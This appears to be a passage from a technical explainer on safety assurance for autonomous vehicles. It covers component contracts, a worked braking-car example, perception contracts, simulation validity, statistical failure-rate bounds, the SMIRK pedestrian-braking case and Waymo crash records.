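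Even strong satisfaction may not be enough if the extra time $\delta$ keeps shrinking. Extra times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on never add up to more than one second. A guarantee such as "the error is at most 2 metres" still holds at the one-second mark, so the argument can continue from there, but "the error is less than 2 metres" may fail at that moment. For guarantees that exclude their limits, such as "less than 2 metres", *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas, 2025) uses a stricter condition called uniform strong satisfaction, in which $\delta$ can't shrink.

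### A worked example with a hidden loop

The numbers in this example are an illustration and don't describe a real car. A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. To keep the example simple, it has only a camera. Its components have these contracts:

- **Camera:** if the car is level to within one degree, the reported distance is within 2 metres of the true distance.
- **Controller:** if the reported distance is at or below a threshold $T$, the controller orders full braking.
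- **Brakes:** on a dry road, full braking slows the car by 8 m/s².

The delay from the picture to the braking force is 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 2 metres. It then needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. In the worst case, the camera also reports the obstacle as 2 metres further away than it is. The smallest safe threshold is therefore

$$T = 25 + 2 + 2 = 29 \text{ metres}$$

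With this threshold, the car begins to slow down at least 25 metres before the obstacle and stops just in time.

However, hard braking pushes the front of the car down. Suppose this tilts the camera by two degrees and increases its error to as much as 6 metres. When the car starts braking 25 metres from the obstacle, the camera may report 31 metres. This is above the threshold of 29 metres, so the controller releases the brakes. If it releases them for only 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 2 metres at nearly full speed and has 23 metres left. It hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{400 - 2 \times 8 \times 23} \approx 5.7$ m/s, or about 20 km/h.

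Every component has satisfied its contract. The brakes responded correctly, but their response made the camera's assumption false, and the camera's contract allows any error when that assumption is false.

The developers could make the controller keep braking until the car stops, whatever the camera reports, or they could show that the error never exceeds 6 metres at this tilt and raise the threshold to 33 metres. The first change makes a false alarm more serious, because the car can't release the brakes until it has stopped. The higher threshold makes the car brake for obstacles further away.

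In the assurance case, the missing claim is "the car is level to within one degree whenever the controller uses the camera's distance". It belongs directly below the claim that the car stops in time, beside the claims about the three components, because no single component can support it. It should be a goal, and for this car the evidence would refute it. The developers would then have to change the design and replace the goal with a true one, such as "once braking has begun, the controller ignores the camera until the car stops".

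A program that compares contracts might not have found the problem. A brake supplier would naturally list the deceleration in its contract, but not the angle of another supplier's camera. If the camera's contract doesn't mention tilt either, the program has no mismatch to detect.

### Interactions that component results miss

Tilt is an example of feedback through the physical world. Three other kinds of interaction can also invalidate an argument made of correct component results:

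| Interaction | Example | Claim the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical feedback | Braking tilts the camera. | The distance is accurate enough whenever the controller uses it. |
| Shared cause | Rain affects the laser sensor and the camera. | At least two of the three sensors are accurate in all permitted weather. |
| Conflicting functions | Braking and evasive steering need the same tyre grip. | The combined commands never exceed the available grip. |
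| Timing | Several small delays add up. | The total delay stays within the limit used to calculate the threshold. |

Vin and colleagues' example shows how a shared cause can undermine redundancy among sensors. The laser sensor's guarantee holds only when there is no rain or snow, the radar's holds only if the vehicle ahead is at least a certain width, and the learned camera system has none. If the car follows a motorcycle in the rain, all three sensors may lack a valid guarantee. The median filter still works correctly, but its output error then has no guaranteed limit.

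Braking and steering can conflict because they share the tyres' grip. In a simple model where the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, braking at 6 m/s² leaves $\sqrt{8^2 - 6^2} \approx 5.3$ m/s² for steering, and full braking leaves none. Separate proofs that the car can brake in time and that it can steer around an obstacle therefore don't show that it can do both at once.

Timing problems can arise even if every part meets its own time limit. If the camera, the controller and the brakes each have a limit of 0.1 seconds, the total delay can reach 0.3 seconds. The car then travels 6 metres instead of 2 before it starts to slow down, so the threshold has to rise from 29 to 33 metres.

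Interactions between robots need similar attention. Liu and colleagues describe them with three networks: which robots affect each other physically, which can communicate, and whose tasks depend on whom. Their method requires each robot to be able to communicate with every robot its task depends on. A developer could include this condition in the assurance case as a claim about the team.

Hazard analysis helps developers find claims of this kind. In STPA, a widely used method, analysts ask whether each control action could be dangerous if the system doesn't provide it, provides it in the wrong situation, provides it too early or too late, or stops it too soon. For the braking car, they would ask what could make the controller stop full braking too soon. A sudden increase in the reported distance could do this, and the analysts can then look for causes of that increase, including tilt. Each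 cause they find becomes a new claim in the argument or a reason to change the design.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that combined such analyses with safety arguments. One concerned a mine-inspection drone that has to retrace its path and land safely after a failure, such as signal loss. The team added a dependent failure analysis, which looks for events that disable several parts at once and for failures that spread from one part to another. This analysis matters because the drone's return function is useful only if it survives the failure that triggers it.

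In the other project, developers used bowtie diagrams, GSN and runtime monitors for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables. A bowtie diagram has a dangerous event in the middle, its causes and the measures against them on one side, and its consequences and the measures that limit them on the other. A fault in a sensor that supports measures on both sides can both cause the event and worsen its consequences. Farrell and colleagues don't report how many interactions either analysis found or missed, so the projects illustrate the methods but don't show how complete the results are.

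### Contracts for learned perception

The camera in the worked example has a fixed error limit of 2 metres, but the tolerable error depends on the situation, as with TaxiNet. A car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, developed a way to calculate contracts that take this into account.

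They start with an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves if it knows its true position. A perception contract $PC$ then says which estimates $\hat{p}$ are acceptable when the true position is $p$:

$$x \in \text{Inv} \ \land \ PC(p, \hat{p}) \ \Rightarrow \ f(x, g(\hat{p})) \in \text{Inv}$$

Here $x$ is the state of the system, $g$ is the controller's response to the estimate, and $f$ gives the next state. Astorga and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the network meets the contract in every state the system can reach and the model covers all the real system's movements. The proof is by induction over steps, so it also accounts for the loop between perception and control.

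As with TaxiNet, developers can only test whether the network meets the contract. They need to know the true position for every test picture, for example from extra sensors on a test track.

The team's program, Perceptor, learns contracts from labelled pictures. It builds a decision tree that accepts all the safe estimates in the data. A solver then searches for an estimate that the tree accepts but that would take the system out of the invariant. If the solver finds one, Perceptor adds that estimate to the data and builds a new tree.

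The invariant needs some slack for this to work. The original invariant for a lane-tracking car required every step to bring the car closer to the centre line. Near the line, even a tiny error can make the car steer the wrong way, but this isn't dangerous, so the revised invariant is looser there.

The lane-tracking evaluation of Perceptor divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions and used 24,144 simulated pictures. In the most general version, with speeds from 2.5 to 3 m/s, Perceptor found a contract for every region. The evaluation also tested contracts on 800 new simulated drives. With the relaxed invariant, the contracts correctly separated safe from unsafe estimates in about 99.9% of cases in regions where all the training examples were safe, and in 80% to 89% of cases in the other regions. For a robot that drives between rows of crops, Perceptor found contracts for all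 25 regions.

These results don't show that the lane-tracking car is safe. In some training pictures, the car was near the edge of the road and facing outwards, and the network's error would have made the controller steer it off. The contracts exclude such estimates, but the network still produces them. In some cases, the solver reported only false counterexamples, and the team accepted the contract without a complete proof. An assurance case should show such a contract as an open proof obligation.

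A contract can reveal problems even when a test drive is safe. In one image, the network recognised two lanes instead of three, so the car misjudged its position. The mistake did no harm at low speed, but the estimate still violated the contract because it would have been dangerous at a higher speed.

Later studies also looked for conditions in which a contract fails. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analysed an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates, and identified a low sun as a possible cause of unsafe behaviour. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calculated a contract together with an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is permitted to operate. The program fits a contract to sample pictures and checks whether the aircraft would still converge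 on its landing path. If the check fails, the program narrows the domain and repeats the process.

They applied this to a landing approach that begins 2.3 kilometres from the runway. They varied the brightness and the sun's position in simulated pictures, and the brightness and the amount of snow in Google Earth pictures of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. The program found a contract and a set of permitted conditions in both cases.

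The proof requires the contract to cover every estimate, but the samples support only a claim about a chosen share of them. If that share were 99% and the camera took ten pictures per second, the estimates from about 23 of the 2,300 pictures in a 230-second approach could fall outside the contract.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, show that such gaps can matter. While the car drives, their method uses a learned contract in reverse to work out which true situations could have produced the network's estimate, and the controller responds to the riskiest one. They tested it in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe, under conditions that included rain and fog. The correction kept the car safe in 33 and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other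 12 failed because the learned contract didn't always cover the network's real errors.

### Building the argument from contracts

Contracts can also provide the structure of the assurance case. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, propose one GSN module for each component and one for each connection between contracts. A component module contains the argument that the component meets its guarantee if its assumptions hold. A connection module, which they call a refinement module, contains the argument that an assumption the component relies on follows from a guarantee or assumption elsewhere in the system. The GSN standard calls this kind of connecting module a "contract", although it isn't a pair of assumption and guarantee.

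In this structure, the tilt problem belongs in a connection module, which has to support the camera module's assumption that the car is level to within one degree. The brakes' contract would guarantee that full braking tilts the car by at most two degrees. That doesn't ensure the one-degree limit, so the connection module would remain incomplete. This exposes the problem only if somebody has written the tilt into the contracts. The developers would also need a module with an argument over time for the loop from the camera through the controller and brakes back to the camera.

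McGeorge and Glomsrud work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. They see an advantage in letting specialists write the component modules without learning the theory of contracts. Adler and Klaes similarly want manufacturers to build their assurance cases from their suppliers' cases. McGeorge and Glomsrud draw on industrial experience but explain the method with an abstract system of three components, and they don't measure whether it saves work or prevents mistakes.

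Computers can assemble some of these structures. *Hierarchical Contract-Based Synthesis for Assurance Cases* describes a library in which each entry states that a network of smaller contracts refines a larger one. A program starts from an overall contract and combines suitable entries into a hierarchy. *Computer-Aided Generation of Assurance Cases* describes a program that also uses patterns for arguments and for assessing confidence in them. For the braking car, a library entry could replace "the car stops in time" with contracts for the camera, the controller and the brakes. If the entry omits tilt, every case that uses it will have the same gap.

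### A learned controller with a backup

Developers can sometimes avoid proving anything about how a learned controller behaves. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor lets the learned controller operate only while a simpler, verified backup could still take over safely. At every update, the monitor checks whether the backup could keep the system safe starting from any state that the system could reach before the next update. If not, it switches to the backup.

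The argument for such a system needs these claims:

- The backup keeps the system safe from every state in $R$.
- The monitor switches in time, whatever the learned controller commands.
- The monitor and the backup receive sufficiently accurate information.
- The backup's action doesn't create a new danger.

Suppose a learned controller sets the braking car's speed and the backup is full braking. The 29-metre threshold was based on a constant speed during the 0.1-second delay, but the learned controller might accelerate. At 3 m/s², the car covers 2.015 metres during the delay and reaches 20.3 m/s. It then needs 25.8 metres to stop. With the 2-metre distance error, the monitor has to switch to the backup at a reported distance of about 29.8 metres.

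*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines the Simplex architecture with contracts. In its proof rule, one component guarantees $p$ unconditionally and the other guarantees $q$ if $p$ holds, so the whole system satisfies $q$. The reasoning isn't circular because only the second component relies on the other. Each guarantee covers one update period, and induction extends it to the system's entire run.

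The claim about accurate information is often the difficult one. If the monitor and the backup use the same learned camera system as the learned controller, an error in the reported distance can mislead all three. So although the developers don't need a proof about the controller's network, they still need evidence about the camera system's network. A separate radar would help, provided the conditions that cause camera errors don't disable it.

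Switching from the learned controller to the backup controller can be dangerous. If the backup brakes fully on a motorway, it may prevent a collision with an obstacle ahead but cause one with a lorry close behind, so the hazard analysis has to cover the backup's actions as well as the learned controller's.

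## What can a simulation result support?

Developers can use a simulator to try out situations that are too dangerous to stage, such as a backup controller that brakes fully in front of a lorry. They usually report the result as a number, like the 9,990 passes in 10,000 runs for the braking car. On its own, that number doesn't support any claim about the car. A complete version might be:

> Version 4.2 of the braking software ran in simulator S on 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from distribution D. In 9,990 of them, the car stopped without touching the vehicle ahead.

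The claim has five parts, and a change to any of them changes its meaning:

- Version: a retrained network can fail in scenarios that the old one passed.
- Distribution: D determines how often the car meets rain, motorcycles or a low sun.
- Property: "without touching" counts a stop one centimetre short of the other vehicle as a pass.
- Number of runs: a small sample can't support a claim about a very low failure rate.
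- Simulator: the same software can pass in one simulator and fail in another.

ISO 34505, a standard on test scenarios for automated driving, requires similar details for each test case: an identifier, objectives, inputs, steps, a platform and expected results (ISO, 2025). To support a claim about a failure rate, developers also have to state how they chose the tests.

### Random samples and searches for failures

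Developers can draw scenarios at random or search for scenarios in which the system fails. A random sample supports a limit on the failure rate. A search finds counterexamples, but the share of failures among its results does not measure how often the system fails in use.

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) searched for failures of PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians. In each scenario, a car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses from the right. The search could vary the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. It kept the scenarios with the smallest distances and the shortest times to collision, combined and slightly altered them, and repeated this for 150 minutes.

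Forty such searches in the simulator PreScan produced 400 scenarios, all involving a collision or a near miss. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of them (57%). Because the search selected dangerous encounters, this percentage is not PeVi's miss rate for pedestrians in general. For the same reason, a search that finds no failures doesn't establish a low failure rate.

A single counterexample can refute a claim such as "the car always stops at stop signs", at least for the simulated car. In *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*, Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to turn rules from the Texas driving handbook into scenarios for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. One driving system ignored a stop sign, another hit the vehicle ahead, and a third didn't react to a pedestrian. The team sent the logs to the developers, who used them to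 find the causes. In an assurance case, such a search can support the claim that developers looked for failures by a stated method and dealt with the ones they found.

### From clean runs to a failure rate

Suppose a team draws $n$ scenarios at random and independently, and the system fails in $k$ of them. The Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper limit $p$ on the true failure probability at a chosen confidence $c$:

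$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 1-c$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures if the true failure probability is $p$. At 95% confidence, the method solves for the value of $p$ at which this probability is 5%. Any higher $p$ would make $k$ or fewer failures even less likely.

With no failures, only the term for $i=0$ remains:

$$(1-p)^n = 1-c \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-(1-c)^{1/n}$$

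For 3,000 clean runs at 95% confidence, this gives $1-0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$, or 0.1%. A handy approximation at this confidence is $3/n$.

| Runs | Failures | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.17% |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% |

The limit is per run, not per kilometre or per hour. If each run is one braking encounter and a car has 20 of them a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means about one failure every 50 days. So 3,000 clean runs are weak evidence that a safety-critical function is safe.

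The formula also assumes that the team decided on the sample in advance. Suppose the team tests 20 versions of the software, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, on 3,000 new scenarios each. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one version shows none is about 64%. If the team reports only that version, the stated confidence of 95% is wrong, so an assessor also needs to know about the samples the team didn't report.

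Replaying old scenarios causes a similar problem. If developers fix a failure and rerun the same 3,000 scenarios without seeing another failure, they may only have adapted the software to those scenarios. They need a new random sample to claim the limit for the new version.

Successive camera images aren't independent runs, for the same reason that the braking car's misses in a low sun weren't independent. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) adds that each control action affects what the sensors record next. Developers can avoid this problem by counting each complete run as one result.

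### When the simulated mix differs from real use

A limit from random sampling holds for the distribution that the team sampled. To apply it to real use, developers have to compare that distribution with the operational profile. If $r$ is the largest ratio between a situation's probability in use and its probability in the simulation, then:

$$\Pr_{\text{use}}(\text{failure}) \le r \cdot \Pr_{\text{sim}}(\text{failure})$$

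Suppose 1% of the simulated scenarios have a low sun, but 10% of real encounters do, and the two mixes are otherwise the same. Then $r = 10$, and the limit from 3,000 clean runs rises from 0.1% to 1%. Only about 30 of those runs had a low sun, so they could easily have missed a weakness in that condition.

If a situation never occurs in the simulation, $r$ is infinite and the formula gives no limit. This could happen with a lorry lying on its side, if the engineers didn't think to include one. They would then need separate evidence that such situations are rare enough, or that the car handles them.

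A team can make its result less sensitive to the mix of conditions by sampling each condition separately. With 3,000 failure-free runs in low sun and another 3,000 in other light, it can claim at least 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% in both conditions. That limit holds however common low sun is. The confidence is lower than for either limit alone because either one could be wrong. Within each condition, the simulated scenarios still have to match real ones.

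Researchers often choose a convenient distribution instead of a realistic one. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes tests in which the vehicle ahead brakes at 3 to 7.5 m/s², with all values equally likely. Half of these runs involve braking harder than 5.25 m/s², which is unusual in everyday traffic. The vehicle ahead never travels faster than 30 km/h, so the tests can't support a claim about motorways. This design is useful for comparing braking methods, but the share of runs that end in a collision doesn't estimate the collision rate on real roads.

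### Is the simulator valid?

A simulator may reproduce stopping distances accurately but model rain on a camera lens badly. The side claim that the simulator is valid should therefore state the purpose it is valid for. This claim needs evidence, so it should be a goal rather than an assumption.

In some assurance cases, the simulator appears only in a context box. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, present a case for SimLingo, which drives using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and the attached context is that it runs in the CARLA simulator. The case is therefore about a simulated car, and a company that wanted to use it for a real one would have to add a goal that results from CARLA carry over to real driving, and find evidence for it. *Defeater Cards*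 (2026), which proposes a way of documenting doubts about assurance cases, gives this kind of mismatch between evidence and claim as one of its examples.

A system can look safe in simulation because of how the simulated traffic behaves. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated one car following another and made the car in front brake. In a pilot, the cars never collided because the default driver model keeps very large gaps. The study then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive to reproduce the short gaps found in real traffic. If the pilot had consisted of 4,200 runs without a collision, the binomial upper limit on the collision rate would have been 0.07%, but that limit would have applied only to unusually cautious drivers.

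Borg and colleagues tested directly how much the choice of simulator matters. They repeated their search in a second commercial simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and found 236 scenarios in which PeVi missed the pedestrian. They then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one:

| Scenarios in which PeVi missed the pedestrian | Missed again | Detected this time | No longer a collision or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
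| 229 from PreScan, repeated in Pro-SiVIC | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| 236 from Pro-SiVIC, repeated in PreScan | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

The PeVi software was identical in both simulators, and the team had removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes as similar as possible. But the pedestrian was still a man in one simulator and a woman in the other, with different clothes and running styles, and mountains hid the horizon in Pro-SiVIC. The simulators also calculated movement differently. When the team repeated the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian changed by at least 5 metres in 15% of them.

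The failures were also associated with different conditions in each simulator, mostly car speeds above 68 km/h in PreScan and the pedestrian's direction and speed in Pro-SiVIC. The only consistent finding was that PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scenario, from either search, where the car drove at 72 km/h or more. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators. Their experiment included no real-world comparison, so it can't show which simulator was closer to reality.

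Agreement between simulators can help developers decide which failures to investigate first. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes a method that tests a lane-keeping system in two general-purpose simulators and gives priority to failures that occur in both. Together, the two simulators predicted failures on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular vehicle, better than either did alone. But the twin is also a simulation, and all three could share the same error.

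Developers can also compare simulated events with records of real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which generates crash scenarios using data from real crashes and an AI model that picks out the vehicle most likely to cause trouble. The total variation distance between its mix of crash types and the real mix was 0.093, so the combined share of any group of crash types differed by at most 9.3 percentage points. Without the AI model, the distance was 0.281.

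A distance of 0.093 may be good enough for a search, but not for a claim about a very low failure rate. If a driving system failed only in crash types that CrashSim produces too rarely, its failure rate in the simulation could be up to 9.3 percentage points too low. Behaviour within a crash also differed, with emergency responses making up 22% in the simulation and 32% in reality.

CrashSim illustrates the growing complication that simulators now contain learned components themselves. Some developers use generative world models, which are neural networks that produce the next camera images in response to the car's actions. Such a network may produce convincing images of an ordinary street and still get the physics of a rare accident wrong, so the simulator needs the same kind of scrutiny as the system under test.

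### A standard for qualifying simulators

ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying the "virtual test environments" used to evaluate automated driving systems, on 7 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). It covers both closed-loop tests and open-loop tests, in which the system's output doesn't affect what happens next. ISO's summary of the draft mentions software-only setups and possible extensions to setups with real hardware or a real vehicle. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that there was previously no internationally agreed method for judging such environments.

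The standard provides for qualification at three levels: the environment's performance, the process of developing it, and its usage. For the braking car, these could lead to three side claims:

- Simulated stopping distances match measured ones closely enough.
- The simulator's developers reviewed and tested every change to it.
- The test team used the simulator only for speeds and weather for which it had been checked.

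The third claim matters because people can misuse a good simulator. If engineers checked its tyre model only on dry asphalt, they need new evidence to support a simulated test on ice, even though the program will still compute a result.

ISO/PAS 34506 doesn't cover the validation of individual models, such as those of a sensor or the vehicle's movement, and it doesn't cover the performance of the driving system. Developers therefore need separate evidence that, for example, the camera model reproduces rain correctly. Manufacturers can use the standard to support the evidence they submit under new UN rules, but they must still meet those rules. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British self-driving company that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that he hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

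### SMIRK: a complete case in a simulator

SMIRK is the pedestrian braking system whose data requirements allow only one person per image. The Swedish research institute RISE and several companies developed it for research. The safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* follows AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring learned components, and uses 34 documents and other items as evidence.

In SMIRK, a radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data, and a set of rules checks that the result is physically plausible. If all the checks succeed, SMIRK brakes fully.

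The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The team found the detector unreliable at close range, so it is active only for objects at least 10 metres away.

The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves at a constant speed in a straight line. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team derived more specific requirements for the detector from this main safety requirement.

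Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images from ESI Pro-SiVIC. They showed three human figures that were absent from the training data (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker), as well as cubes and pyramids. The table compares the results with four of the written requirements:

| Requirement | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
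| Pedestrian missed in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| More than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. About half were pyramids, and the rest were children whose position in the image was marked too imprecisely. The anomaly detector rejected all the pyramids and cubes, but it also rejected many real pedestrians, which raised the share of misses.

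*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* concludes that SMIRK meets all the requirements. However, the written requirements allow more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while the paper's results table allows up to 3%. The complete detector has a rate of 2.3%, so it fails the written requirement. Neither version in the table meets all four requirements as written. An assessor can find this discrepancy only because the team published both the requirements and the results.

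The complete detector also missed the pedestrian in 226 (22%) of the 1,031 images where the pedestrian was partly outside the picture. These images make up only 0.5% of the test data, so they barely affect the averages. Such misses could matter much more on a road where people often step out from the side.

The 208,884 images don't support a binomial limit, because the walks they come from aren't a random sample of real encounters and the images within each walk aren't independent. The walks are scripted to cover a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances, with 616 walks for each of the three figures.

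The team also tested the whole braking system in the simulator. Six parameters, such as the pedestrian's appearance and the car's speed, gave 2,430 possible combinations. The team selected 25 scenarios intended to include every pair of parameter values at least once, for example a child together with a fast car. This method is efficient for finding faults that depend on two parameters, but it can miss those that depend on three. Another 13 scenarios used simple shapes instead of pedestrians, and the team also ran versions of the scenarios with values changed at random by up to 10%.

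SMIRK started braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds. It never braked for a geometric shape. But two pedestrian scenarios ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at almost that speed. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact.

Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid every collision. It is therefore correct to say that SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios, but false to say that it protected the pedestrian in all of them. Even 25 passes in randomly sampled scenarios would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 11%.

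### What SMIRK's results leave open

One claim in the safety case is that the test platform is representative of the operational platform. This is easy to support for SMIRK because the team tested it in Pro-SiVIC, the simulator it is designed to operate in. For a real car, it would be among the hardest claims in the case to support. Pro-SiVIC is also one of the two simulators that gave different results for PeVi, the system on which SMIRK's design is based.

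The team describes several differences between the simulation and a real road. Apart from moving clouds, almost nothing appears in the simulation unless a script adds it, so the network is shown few objects it might misclassify as a person. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the simple shapes share a different one. The team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests.

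RISE warns that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the problems that machine learning introduces. It assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262 and that somebody else has assured the external software tools.

Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) later argued in *PCICF* that the SMIRK images don't represent city crossings well enough because they never show more than one pedestrian. They created MoreSMIRK, which has 104 crossing patterns with up to three people coming from each side. They use it as a dictionary for classifying crossings in real videos, and tested this on a dataset of more than 150 such videos. The new images could help developers extend SMIRK to busier roads, but the braking system would need new tests and a revised safety case.

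The research programme has moved on to other machines, with a successor project that applies its safety methods to transport robots in factories and delivery robots in public spaces, according to Halmstad University's *SMILE IV*. The project is planned to finish at the end of 2026, according to Vinnova's *Safety analysis and verification/validation of machine learning based systems*. One of its aims is to find ways of combining simulated and real-world data.

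## What do tests of the complete system add?

SMIRK never ran in a physical car, so its safety case contains no system tests. A car that goes on sale needs them, and they can support its assurance case in two ways. They can support the top-level claim directly, because they test the finished car on the behaviour the claim describes. They can also support a claim that a proof or simulation depends on, for example that the real brakes are as strong as the modelled ones.

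Suppose a team drives the braking car at 20 m/s towards a soft dummy vehicle on a dry track. The controller orders full braking at a reported distance of 29 metres, and the car stops 3.8 metres short. For the claim "the car stops in time", this counts as one pass. The same run also produces three measurements for side claims:

| Measurement | Side claim |
|---|---|
| The car slowed by 8.9 m/s². | The brakes achieve at least the 8 m/s² that the proof assumes. |
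| The camera overestimated the distance by 0.7 metres. | The camera's error is at most 2 metres. |
| A simulation of the same run ended 4.2 metres short. | Simulated stopping positions are close enough to real ones. |

Side claims can take fewer tests to support, because a measurement contains more information than a pass or a fail. If deceleration averages 8.9 m/s² over 20 stops, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the assumed value of 8 is 4.5 standard deviations below the average. If the values follow a normal distribution, about three stops in a million fall short of 8. But 20 stops are too few to establish that the distribution is normal so far from the average, and tests of one car with new brake pads don't represent a car with worn pads and a full boot.

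Physical tests can also refute a side claim. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris, whose developers tested it in simulation and on a physical testbed. The physical tests exposed hardware limitations that affected requirements which had looked satisfactory in simulation.

### How far does a car have to drive?

Supporting a claim directly with system tests takes many tests when failures are rare. Under the binomial bound, claiming with 95% confidence that fewer than one emergency stop in 10,000 ends in a collision requires about 30,000 tests without a collision. At ten minutes each, they would take 5,000 hours.

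Deaths on the road are far rarer. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, repeat the calculation with the American rate for 2013, 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. If the cars have no fatal crash, the binomial bound gives the distance $n$ they need at 95% confidence:

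$$n \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover the required distance. A single fatality would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

It takes even longer to show a modest improvement. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, they must drive about 5 billion miles to demonstrate it. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 fatalities and the cars about 43. At 95% confidence, the margin of error on a count of 43 is about 11, which is just small enough to distinguish the two.

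Bad performance shows up much sooner. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested, and it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

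### What Waymo's record supports

Kalra and Paddock's distances now look achievable. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 183 crashes, compared with 1,024 at the human rate. With so many crashes, chance has little influence on the result, and the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is roughly 0.58 to 0.78.

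The human rate includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The human rate covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have reduced injuries on the streets where they drive. But Waymo says the total distance is still too short for a separate claim about deaths. The 275 million miles would be enough only if one unchanged system drove them all without a fatality, and Waymo's figures combine all its software releases.

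The average also conceals large differences:

| Part of the record | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 65% |
| Crashes with other vehicles at intersections | 96% |
| Front-to-rear crashes with other vehicles | 48% |

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Across four markets, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin its rate was higher. Waymo's own data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results are compatible because they cover different periods and types of crash.

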